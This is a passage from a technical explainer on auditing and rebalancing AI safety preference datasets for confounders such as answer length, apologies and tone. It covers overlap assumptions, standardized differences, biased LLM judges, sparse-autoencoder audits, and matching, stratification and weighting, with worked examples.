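- **No unobserved confounding:** the potential outcomes are independent of which texts an annotator sees. This can fail when people write their own prompts, as in the earlier example of medical experts.
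- **Overlap:** every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing, or 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

The first assumption is doubtful for Anthropic's harmlessness data if a developer reads its labels as "this answer is better", because annotators picked the more harmful answer in each pair and the other one became the winner.

No dataset could satisfy the third assumption literally, since nearly every possible text is missing from it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move from texts to latent features, meaning underlying properties that the data does not list. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic (z^X). Others belong to an answer in the context of its prompt, such as accuracy, length or style (z^T for the first answer and z′^T for the second). If these features capture everything that affects the annotators' rewards, overlap among features is enough:

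0 < P(z^X, z^T, z′^T) < 1 for every combination of values

The expected label for a new pair then equals the average label of existing pairs with the same features. A reward model can score a refusal that wasn't in its training data because the data included refusals of the same kind.

Even this is hard to achieve. With one yes-or-no feature for the prompt and five for each answer, there are 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 combinations. Some cannot exist, because no safe answer contains working break-in steps. But the assumptions are sufficient, not necessary, so a dataset with gaps may still support good predictions. A reasonable target for safety pairs is that each *nuisance* attribute appears in both safer and less safe answers, for every main kind of prompt. Operational detail is exempt because it is part of what the pair is meant to teach.

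### What missing combinations cost

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, to test the effect of weak overlap. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs, choosing how strongly the differences between answers on the two scores were correlated. They trained the reward models on only the texts and which answer won. They tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation, and on reversed pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

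| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Reversed pairs are harder whatever the correlation, because the two scores differ in opposite directions and leave the answers closer together, so the fair comparison is down each column. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on reversed pairs and 1.7 points on similar ones. An ordinary test set would therefore have revealed little of the drop.

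This happens because only pairs in which the two scores disagree can show which score matters more. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The share falls from 50% at a correlation of zero to about 14% at 0.9, which reduces the number of useful pairs from 7,500 to roughly 2,150. Every combination still occurs, so a much larger dataset could in principle repair the damage. UltraFeedback has this problem too, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two scores across the whole dataset, close to the third row of the table.

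Both attributes in this experiment were desirable, so it concerns overlap in general, not a link between safety and poor output. The second experiment comes closer to that link, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which the labeling objective matches the type of prompt. An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing judgments, such as which answer to a provocative prompt is more *helpful*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the share of the 30,000 training pairs in which objective and prompt type matched, from half to all.

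They compared three reward models that each took the objective as an input. The base model attached the objective to the text. The multihead model built a shared representation of the prompt and answer, then passed it to one of two scoring networks, for helpfulness or harmlessness. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the objective from the shared representation. The representation was trained to make this prediction difficult, in order to remove clues about the type of prompt that had no bearing on quality.

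The table gives accuracy on mismatched test pairs, such as provocative prompts judged for helpfulness.

| Mismatched pairs in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (50%) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 6,000 (20%) | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 3,000 (10%) | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| none | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did slightly better with 3,000 mismatched training pairs than the base model did with 9,000 (58.9% against 58.4%). With none, all three models scored just below 55%, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model. Those two designs still scored higher on matched pairs, at 67.9% and 68.4% against the base model's 64.1%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would have concluded that they had worked.

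A better architecture can therefore make better use of a small overlap, but it cannot make up for having none. If annotators never judge the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts, the model has to extrapolate from other prompts. The exact accuracies deserve some caution because the mismatched labels were synthetic and the team trained small networks on top of a frozen language model instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

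### When equal answers make worse data

Making the two answers in every pair equal on everything measurable can introduce bias. Epidemiologists call one form of this problem overadjustment bias, where controlling for a variable increases bias instead of reducing it. This often happens because the variable is a mediator, a step through which the cause has its effect.

*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data on education and breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowers cancer risk by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Overall, educated women's risk is 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking increases the difference to 13 points because it removes the protection that comes from smoking less.

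Length can mediate the effect of safety on annotators' choices, because answering safely shortens the answer and length affects which answer they choose. If annotators like safety but dislike losing the information in a longer answer, equal-length pairs will overstate how much they like safe answers at their usual length. If they prefer shorter answers, equal-length pairs will understate it.

Whether holding length equal counts as overadjustment depends on what the developer wants to estimate. A developer who wants to know which complete answer people prefer should let length vary, but one who wants a reward for safety apart from length has reason to hold length fixed, because the target is then the direct effect of safety. Most developers who build safety pairs probably want that direct effect, so the causal objection alone doesn't rule out equal lengths.

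The practical objection, that matching length can require padding, is stronger. Suppose the harmful wifi answer has 200 words, 120 of them break-in steps. A good safe answer might keep the other 80 and add 50 words of reasons and alternatives, for a total of 130. The writer then has to add 70 words of padding to reach 200. If this happens throughout the dataset, the preferred answers will be as long as the rejected ones but regularly padded, and training can reward padding for the same reason it would have rewarded shortness.

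Selecting pairs matched for length from existing answers causes similar trouble. These pairs often combine an unusually wordy safe answer with an unusually thin harmful one, so they are poor examples of what either kind normally looks like.

Equalizing length can also erase a preference that people are right to have, such as choosing the longer answer because it contains more of what they need. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits an answer's chance of winning into two components: desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and toxicity and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length.

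The right length also depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that depends on the squared distance between an answer's conciseness and an ideal level, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. No single bonus or penalty for length could fit both tasks. A safety dataset has the same problem, because a blunt request for help with a crime may need only a few sentences, while a question about medication may need several paragraphs.

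The direction of a preference averaged over different prompts can depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose annotators prefer the shorter answer 70% of the time on harmful prompts and 20% of the time on harmless ones. In an even mixture, the shorter answer wins 45% of the time. In a dataset with 90% harmful prompts, it wins 65% of the time, although the annotators' preferences are the same. Forcing the rate to 50% within each kind of prompt would hide both preferences. The sensible aim is to stop the reward for brevity on harmful prompts from spreading to harmless ones, which requires both kinds of prompt in the data.

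### A procedure, with the wifi pair worked through

The arguments above suggest the following order of decisions:

1. Write down what the safety policy forbids an answer to contain, and let the two answers differ on that.
2. For each remaining difference, ask whether a skilled writer could remove it without making the answer less safe. If so, hold it equal, or let it favor each side about equally often across the dataset.
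3. If a difference follows from leaving out forbidden content, allow it, but remove any excess. Don't pad the safe answer to close the gap.
4. Decide whether the right level of the attribute depends on the prompt. If it does, make comparisons within each kind of prompt.
5. List the combinations that are still missing, and collect pairs to fill the most important gaps.

The eight-word refusal in the original wifi pair scores 1 on the four-point helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues used. The developer writes a new winning answer with a refusal to explain the break-in, a reason (entering someone's network without permission invades their privacy), and two alternatives (asking the neighbor for a guest password or using a phone as a hotspot). This answer would probably score 3, the level for concrete alternatives that advance the user's stated goal.

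| Difference | Kind | Decision for the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in steps | part of safety | only the losing answer has them |
| Declining | part of safety for this request | the winner declines once, in plain words |
| Length | side effect | about 130 words against 200, with no padding |
| Other detail | accident | both answers are specific to wifi |
| Hedging | accident | neither has a general disclaimer |
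| Tone | accident | both are friendly, and neither apologizes or lectures |
| Writer | accident | the same model writes both |

The safe answer is still 70 words shorter, and it wins. A second pair can offset this by comparing the same 130-word safe answer with a harmful one that names a password-cracking tool in a single line. The safe answer is the longer one in this pair, so the shorter answer no longer always wins.

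Step-by-step instructions appear only in a losing answer, though, so a model trained only on these pairs might learn to avoid instructions in general. The dataset therefore also needs a prompt from someone who has forgotten the password to their *own* router, for which 200 words of numbered steps should beat a polite refusal.

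## Checking a preference dataset for confounding

Most developers start with an existing dataset, and before they match or rewrite any pairs, they need to know which nuisance attributes already correlate with safety in it. The five-step audit below starts with simple counts and ends with a search for attributes that nobody thought to list. It requires a safety label for each answer and a record of which answer was preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF includes both. If a dataset records only the preferred answer, someone has to label a sample of its answers for safety first.

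### Step 1: Count the combinations

The simplest check is a table with safety on one side and a nuisance attribute on the other. An empty or nearly empty cell shows where the data lack overlap.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted refusals in two datasets for training safety classifiers, which are models that screen chatbot responses for harm. The datasets contain single labeled responses, not preference pairs, but the counting works the same way. These are the counts for responses to harmful prompts:

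| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labeled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labeled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

None of the 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful, compared with 114 of 19,750 (0.6%) in GR-Train. If refusal and harm were unrelated, WildGuardMix would contain about 4,170 harmful refusals. A lower number is expected because refusing a harmful request is usually safe. But a refusal can still insult the person who made the request, and WildGuardMix has no examples of harmful refusals. Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data with this gap rely on refusal wording.

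The third row of the table matters more for output quality because it counts safe responses that are not refusals. Refusals make up 82% of the unharmful responses in WildGuardMix and 87% in GR-Train. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Some are direct refusals, while others offer different help, explain the harm or try to move the conversation to a safer topic. They make the safe responses more varied but add no harmful refusals.

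An auditor should count preference pairs as well as individual answers, because a dataset may contain many long safe answers and many short harmful ones without pairing one with the other. A useful table shows how often the safer answer is shorter, about the same length or longer, with a separate row for each kind of prompt. Small samples can mislead. If an auditor reads 100 refusals and finds none that are harmful, the true rate of harmful refusals could still be as high as about 3%.

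### Step 2: Measure each difference on a common scale

Counting works well for yes-or-no attributes such as an apology. For length, a better measure is the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two averages by a typical spread:

d = (mean of safe answers − mean of unsafe answers) / √[(SD²safe + SD²unsafe) / 2]

Suppose the safe answers in a dataset average 120 tokens with a standard deviation (SD) of 60, and the unsafe ones average 210 with an SD of 100. The typical spread is √[(3,600 + 10,000) / 2], or about 82.5 tokens. Dividing the difference in means, −90 tokens, by this spread gives a d of about −1.09. Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients usually aim for values between −0.1 and 0.1. This length gap is almost 11 times that limit.

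The same formula works for a yes-or-no attribute, with proportions as the averages and p(1 − p) as the squared SD. If 60% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe answers apologize, d is about 1.45, so apologies are even more unbalanced than length in this dataset. A trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset, but d doesn't grow just because the dataset is large.

However, d ignores the pairing. If the lengths in the example roughly follow normal curves and are independent, the safe answer is the shorter one in about 78% of pairs. If the lengths within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because some prompts call for longer answers, the figure is about 85%. The auditor should report this percentage alongside d, since preference training uses differences within pairs.

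An average over the whole dataset can also hide opposite patterns, so the audit has to check each kind of prompt separately. In an even mixture of Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, for example, the opposite length gaps would nearly cancel, leaving an average difference of less than two tokens.

The limit of 0.1 makes sense for accidental differences such as apologies. It is too strict for length, since some of the difference in length is a side effect of safety. A large difference in length is a reason to read some of the pairs and check whether the safe answers omit more than they need to.

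### Step 3: Predict the winner from nuisance attributes alone

Several small differences can add up to a strong signal. To test for this, the auditor trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to pick the preferred answer using only the differences between the two answers in features such as length and the number of list items, apologies and hedging phrases. The auditor should shuffle which answer comes first and test the classifier on prompts it was not trained on.

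Accuracy near 50% means these attributes barely predict the winner. With 1,000 test pairs, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%, so 60% would be a clear warning. In the earlier invented example, where the shorter answer won 800 of 1,000 pairs, a classifier given only the lengths would be right 80% of the time. A classifier that reads the text can also pick up the habits of particular models.

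The classifier's accuracy may be high because the attributes accompany safety or simply because people like them. Running the classifier on pairs whose two answers are equally safe helps distinguish these explanations, because it shows what annotators prefer when safety is not at stake. Adding the safety label to the classifier's inputs fails when the safer answer always wins, because the label then predicts every winner and length appears to add nothing. A reward model doesn't get that label, so it can still gain from using length.

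Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in their clinical study, *Preferred, Not Safer*. Using 5,168 comparisons, they tried to predict which of two medical answers a clinician would choose. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Information used | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
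| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the patient for care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The second group, which Elhassan and colleagues call surface features, predicted choices slightly better than the safety ratings did. The two groups overlap heavily, since adding everything else to the safety ratings only raised the fit from 0.551 to 0.731. Clarity and completeness are merits in a medical answer, and length, the only obvious nuisance attribute in the group, has no separate figure. The result is therefore weaker evidence of confounding than it first appears.

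### Step 4: Check that the labels carry safety information

A dataset can pass the first three steps even if its preference labels have little to do with safety. To check for this, raters score the safety of both answers in each pair, preferably without knowing which one won. The auditor then counts how often the winner was safer, equally safe or less safe.

The clinical study provides these counts for medicine. More than 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each answer. Each clinician who chose between two answers also rated both from −2 to +2.

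| Chosen answer, compared with the rejected one | Harmlessness (5,162 comparisons) | Accuracy (5,164 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The chosen answer was no better than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, including the 4.0% in which it was worse. In 19.8% of all comparisons, the chosen answer was no better on any of the safety-related criteria.

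These counts support a narrower claim than Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When the two harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time, so they rarely chose *against* safety. But in 42% of comparisons the ratings were equal, and something else must usually have decided the choice. A developer who treats the labels from those comparisons as safety judgments would be training on that other factor. The 93% may also overstate how closely preference follows safety, because clinicians rated the same answers they were choosing between and could have adjusted their ratings to match their choices.

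The study also breaks down some of its results by length, but not the percentages above. It counts a rating of −1 or lower as a failure.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness failures, by length of the question | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Harmlessness failures, by length of the answer | 22.6% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy failures, by length of the question | 23.7% | 38.7% |
| Accuracy failures, by length of the answer | 24.1% | 49.6% |

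Winning answers were also longer than losing ones on average. Longer answers were more often harmful here, the reverse of the pattern in refusal data. For short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62, but for long answers the correlation was 0.01. The correlation between clinicians' preference and harmlessness fell from 0.25 for short answers to −0.14 for long ones.

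Length may not have caused these results. Harder cases probably get longer answers, and the models were not all tested on the same cases. Case type clearly matters, since 89.9% of responses about heart tracings (ECGs) failed on accuracy or harmlessness. With only 13 models, the correlations could also shift a lot by chance. The same breakdown by length is still worth doing on a preference dataset, because labels that track safety among short answers may not do so among long ones.

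### When a language model rates safety

Expert ratings are expensive, so many auditors will use a language model as the judge in step 4. The judge can have the same bias that the audit is meant to detect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the 2024 generation of models. In one test, each judge compared an answer with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology. The two were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie.

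Most judges favored the apologetic copy. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo, 83 with GPT-4o and 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. Command R favored the other copy by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared answers from two different models and added apologies to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate changed by more than two points with nine of the 11 judges, and by as much as 15.

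Length mattered much less. Lengthening answers without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points. The order of the two answers had the largest effect in the realistic test, up to 29 points, so an auditor should run every comparison in both orders.

Checking the judge against human ratings may not reveal an apology bias. Suppose 80% of safe answers in the human-rated data apologize and no unsafe ones do. A judge that always picks the answer with an apology, and picks at random when neither has one, would agree with people on 90% of pairs containing one safe and one unsafe answer. The judges in the study agreed with people only 62% to 71% of the time. Larger judges usually agreed with people more, but they were not consistently more robust.

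This bias can completely hide the problem in an audit. If most winners in a dataset are apologetic and the judge rates apologetic answers as safer, the labels will seem to contain plenty of information about safety. *EvalSafetyGap* raises a similar concern about layout, since models may format refusals differently from other answers and judges may respond to the format.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried combining judges. Their best panel took a majority vote of three models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was much less sensitive than the individual judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. They suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer.

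Newer judges are better in some respects. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that wording had little effect on most of the eight judges they tested but did sway a few. A grading prompt focused on content reduced the largest effect to about a tenth of its original size. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found severe biases in most of its judges, including strong general-purpose models.

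LLM judges may also fail to apply a developer's own safety policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) reports that 13 judges rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as safe. If a policy allows a general overview of car theft, a judge may still mark such an overview unsafe after reading the policy.

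An auditor can easily repeat the apology test on the dataset by taking a few hundred answers, making copies that differ only in tone or layout, and checking whether the judge rates each copy as tied with its original. A judge that fails this test should not be used to rate safety in that dataset.

### Step 5: Look for attributes nobody listed

The earlier steps can only test attributes that someone thought of. One way to find others is to have a language model read the pairs and suggest reasons for the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses this approach to turn preference data into a short list of written principles, which people can inspect for bias.

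Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a model's internal numbers into more understandable parts. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, x, and most of those numbers mean nothing on their own. The autoencoder converts x into a list of feature strengths, z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = the K strongest values of W₁(x − b), with the rest set to zero

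x̂ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only K features can be active at once, each tends to capture a recurring pattern in the data, such as refusing or using bullet points.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They subtracted the representation of one answer from that of the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features and about four active per pair. A language model then described each feature based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. They tested each description on up to 300 other pairs and dropped the descriptions that failed to predict where the feature appeared. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length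 constant.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting winners. They also revealed more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, so the annotators probably weren't objecting to sustainability itself. But a reward model could apply the same penalty to prompts where sustainability is relevant.

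In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, so the labels tended to favor the less safe answer. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. Reversing the labels also adds 1,000 pairs in which a refusal wins, so a developer who does this should repeat step 1 afterward.

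An auditor could look for confounding by running the same regression to predict which answer is safer instead of which answer won. Any feature that predicts safety but is irrelevant to the safety policy is a candidate nuisance attribute. The feature descriptions are only a starting point, so the auditor still has to read pairs with high and low values of each feature. The representations probably contain little information about factual correctness, so the audit could miss a link between safety and factual errors.

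Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside the reward model instead. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to each model's internal activity. Each feature received a contrast score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total strength in chosen answers, h⁻ is its total in rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-contrast features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating. They scored every pair with these features and removed the lowest-scoring pairs.

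| Training data | Safety, smaller model | Safety, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Without 4% chosen at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| Without the 4% that scored lowest | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The gains were small, and removing more pairs did not increase them. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores from about 91.2 to 93.0, so noise could account for part of its improvement. Scores on ordinary chat also rose slightly.

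For a confounding audit, the main drawback of *SAFER* is that it discards features that separate chosen from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety, which are the ones an auditor most wants to see. An auditor can instead keep the features with high contrast and *low* safety ratings. The feature descriptions also need checking. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet its score of 0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as strong in chosen answers as in rejected ones. The feature may respond to any mention of such material, including a refusal that names it.

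*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoders to audit finished reward models, not datasets. The researchers changed the wording of answers without changing their meaning and kept the cases where the reward model reversed its preference. They then trained small classifiers to tell altered pairs from originals. On paraphrased pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, classifiers that used autoencoder features were right 92% to 95% of the time, while those that used the reward models' raw internal numbers were right 51% to 56% of the time, close to guessing.

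A learned correction based on these features restored the right order in 21% to 65% of the paraphrased pairs, depending on the reward model, and in 81% to 100% of the pairs where the change was an added stock phrase. It also reversed correct preferences in 2% to 15% of unaltered pairs. Because the researchers kept only changes that had already made the reward model rank a pair wrongly, these figures don't show how often ordinary differences in wording would cause the same error.

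## Matching, stratifying and weighting existing answers

An audit will often find that a dataset is usable but lopsided, with many short safe answers and few long ones. The easiest repair is to drop some pairs or give some more weight than others. Neither adds information, so both reduce the effective size of the dataset, by an amount that is quick to calculate.

### Balancing 1,000 pairs

In the invented dataset, the safer answer wins all 1,000 pairs, and it is shorter in 800 of them and longer in 200. To balance the dataset by subsampling, a developer keeps the 200 pairs in which the safer answer is longer, plus a random 200 of the other 800. In the remaining 400 pairs, the weight on shortness falls from 1.39 to ln(200/200) = 0. The weight on the safety signal stays at about 2.20, since the signal is still right about 90% of the time. But the developer loses 600 pairs that contained useful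 information about safety.

Weighting keeps all 1,000. The developer multiplies each pair's loss by the share its group should have, divided by the share it does have:

- safe answer shorter: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- safe answer longer: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

Both groups now have a total weight of 500. The cost shows up in the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average:

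(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

In this example, the standard error of the safety weight is about 0.17 with the 400 subsampled pairs and 0.13 with the 1,000 weighted pairs. Both methods lose more precision as the imbalance grows.

| Safe answer is shorter in | Pairs left after subsampling | Effective sample size with weighting |
|---|---|---|
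| 50% of pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 400 | 640 |
| 95% | 100 | 190 |
| 99% | 20 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | cannot balance |

Weighting always does better by this measure, but never by more than a factor of two. It also amplifies labeling errors. At 99%, each of the ten rare pairs gets a weight of 50, so one wrong label among them does as much damage as about 100 wrong labels among the common pairs. Developers can cap the weights to limit this damage, but that leaves some of the imbalance. The weights can also lose their effect during long training, because once a large model ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin, all the losses are close to zero and multiplying them changes little.

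### Matching exactly or within a tolerance

Balancing lets the two answers in a pair differ in a nuisance attribute, such as whether they apologize, as long as the differences cancel across the dataset. Exact matching is stricter and keeps a pair only if both answers have the same value of the attribute. The attribute then can't help predict which answer wins in any pair.

Pairs matched exactly on length can't teach a model to prefer short answers, but they also can't reduce that preference in a model that already has it. Balanced pairs can, because a model that favors short answers will incur a high loss on the pairs in which the longer answer wins, and training will weaken the preference. Balanced pairs are therefore better for a model that learned a bias from earlier data.

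Moya, Matlia and colleagues used a real exact-matching rule in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026). They wanted clean safety pairs for an experiment with inserted emojis, and they kept a pair from PKU-SafeRLHF only if it met all of these conditions:

- Exactly one of the two answers is safe.
- The safe answer has a harm severity of zero, and the unsafe one has a severity of at least one.
- The annotations mark the safe answer as both the safer and the better one.
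- The same model wrote both answers.
- Neither answer already contains the emoji that the experiment would insert.

They drew 7,000 training pairs at random from those that passed and used 5,000 of them as ordinary preference pairs. They took another 1,023 pairs from the official test split.

Only the same-model condition matches the two answers on a nuisance attribute that a safety dataset would normally have. Most of the other conditions make the labels cleaner. Requiring the labels to agree also helps with quality, because it removes pairs in which the safe answer was judged worse overall. Many of those safe answers were presumably curt refusals. But this requirement does not control for length or tone, and it may remove a prompt entirely if its only safe answers are poor.

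Exact matching on length is impractical because two answers rarely have the same number of tokens. The usual solution is a caliper, a maximum allowed difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes a length caliper in released preference data. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn conversation data. They tried several limits and selected the final model partly by comparing performance with answer length.

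The limit made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on tests where long answers help, especially mathematics. Even so, the model with shorter, more direct answers almost always did better in the developers' informal tests. It also scored better after reinforcement learning. The developers guess, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model, that concise answers made better use of the fixed space available for each response during that training.

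These results are about verbosity in general chat. Safety prompts are a separate category in the *Olmo 3* data, making up about a tenth of the total, and the report doesn't mention a limit for them. The same limit would do little for Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, whose answers average 50 tokens or fewer. To be useful, a caliper has to be narrow compared with the differences in the data being matched.

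A caliper also limits the size of a difference but not its direction. If the safe answer were 20 tokens shorter in every remaining pair, shortness would still predict the winner perfectly. After applying a caliper, the developer should recount how often the safe answer is shorter. Tightening the caliper leaves fewer pairs and, as explained earlier, less typical ones.

### Stratifying by prompt, and combinations that never occur

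Balancing, like the audit, has to be done within each kind of prompt. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs are about hacking and 200 are about medication. The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 balance the full set of pairs, but not either group.

| Prompts | Safe answer shorter | Safe answer longer | Share shorter, before weighting | Share shorter, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 720 | 80 | 90% | 69% |
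| Medication | 80 | 120 | 40% | 14% |

A model that can recognize the topic could still learn to prefer short answers about hacking, and it would prefer long answers about medication more strongly than before. Stratification avoids this by weighting each group of prompts separately. The weights become 0.56 and 5 for hacking, and 1.25 and 0.83 for medication. The safe answer is then shorter in half of the weighted pairs in each group, but the effective sample size drops from 640 to about 410.

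Adding attributes quickly makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer records whether the safe answer is shorter, more apologetic, more hedged, less formatted and less specific than the other. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 strata, which would hold about 31 pairs each if the 1,000 pairs were evenly spread, but they won't be. If each attribute follows the usual pattern in 80% of pairs, independently of the others, the largest stratum contains about 328 pairs and the rarest has an expected count of 0.3. On average, about two of the strata would be empty. Even if none were, weighting them all equally would reduce the effective sample size to about 107.

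With many attributes, developers can estimate the weights instead of counting strata. They take the classifier from the third step of the audit, which sees only the nuisance differences, and train it to guess which answer in a pair is safer. If p is the probability it gives to the answer that really is safer, the pair's weight is

weight = 1 / (2p)

With length as the only attribute, p is 0.8 when the safe answer is shorter and 0.2 when it is longer, which gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5 again. The formula gives each pattern of differences the same total weight as its reverse. For example, pairs in which the safe answer is short and apologetic count for as much in total as pairs in which the *unsafe* answer is short and apologetic. Medical researchers use a similar method, inverse probability weighting, to compare patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments.

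The method needs accurate probabilities, so the developer should repeat the audit on the weighted data. It also needs overlap, because if no pair in the dataset has a long, detailed, unapologetic safe answer, there is nothing to give extra weight to. This gap is visible only in the table of counts. Logistic regression extrapolates from other combinations, so it might give a p of 0.97 for a pattern whose mirror image never occurs, and the resulting weight of 0.52 would look normal.

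A developer with an empty stratum can merge it with a neighboring one, or balance each attribute separately and accept that some combinations remain unbalanced. If the missing combination matters, the developer has to write new pairs.

### Length bias in general data

Most of the evidence on length comes from data about helpfulness, where longer answers tend to win. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used stratification to measure how much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning was just extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter chatbots on three datasets and grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, so a rise in reward within a group can't owe much to length.

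| Dataset | Rise in average reward | Share of the rise within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 0.94 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens during training, so few groups contained many answers from both before and after. In a second run, a stronger penalty for changing the model kept the average at 120 tokens, and the share was still low, at 15%. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, the chatbot beat the original 56% of the time on WebGPT questions, almost as often as the normally trained one (58%). A language model judged these comparisons and may have favored long answers.

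Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the training pairs by length. They grouped the length differences into bins of 10 and balanced the bins so that winners were longer by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount.

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70.0% → 61.9% |
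| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80.0% → 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation in two datasets and hardly changed it in the third. Accuracy fell in all three, and on WebGPT it fell almost to chance. Some of that loss is probably harmless, since a preference for long answers raises accuracy on test pairs with the same bias. The rest may come from having fewer pairs, or from losing real information that correlated with length.

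*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a simpler stratified test. It reports a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A model that relies on length does very well on the first group and badly on the second. Developers of safety data could use this test without new labels.

### When a length correction rewards refusals

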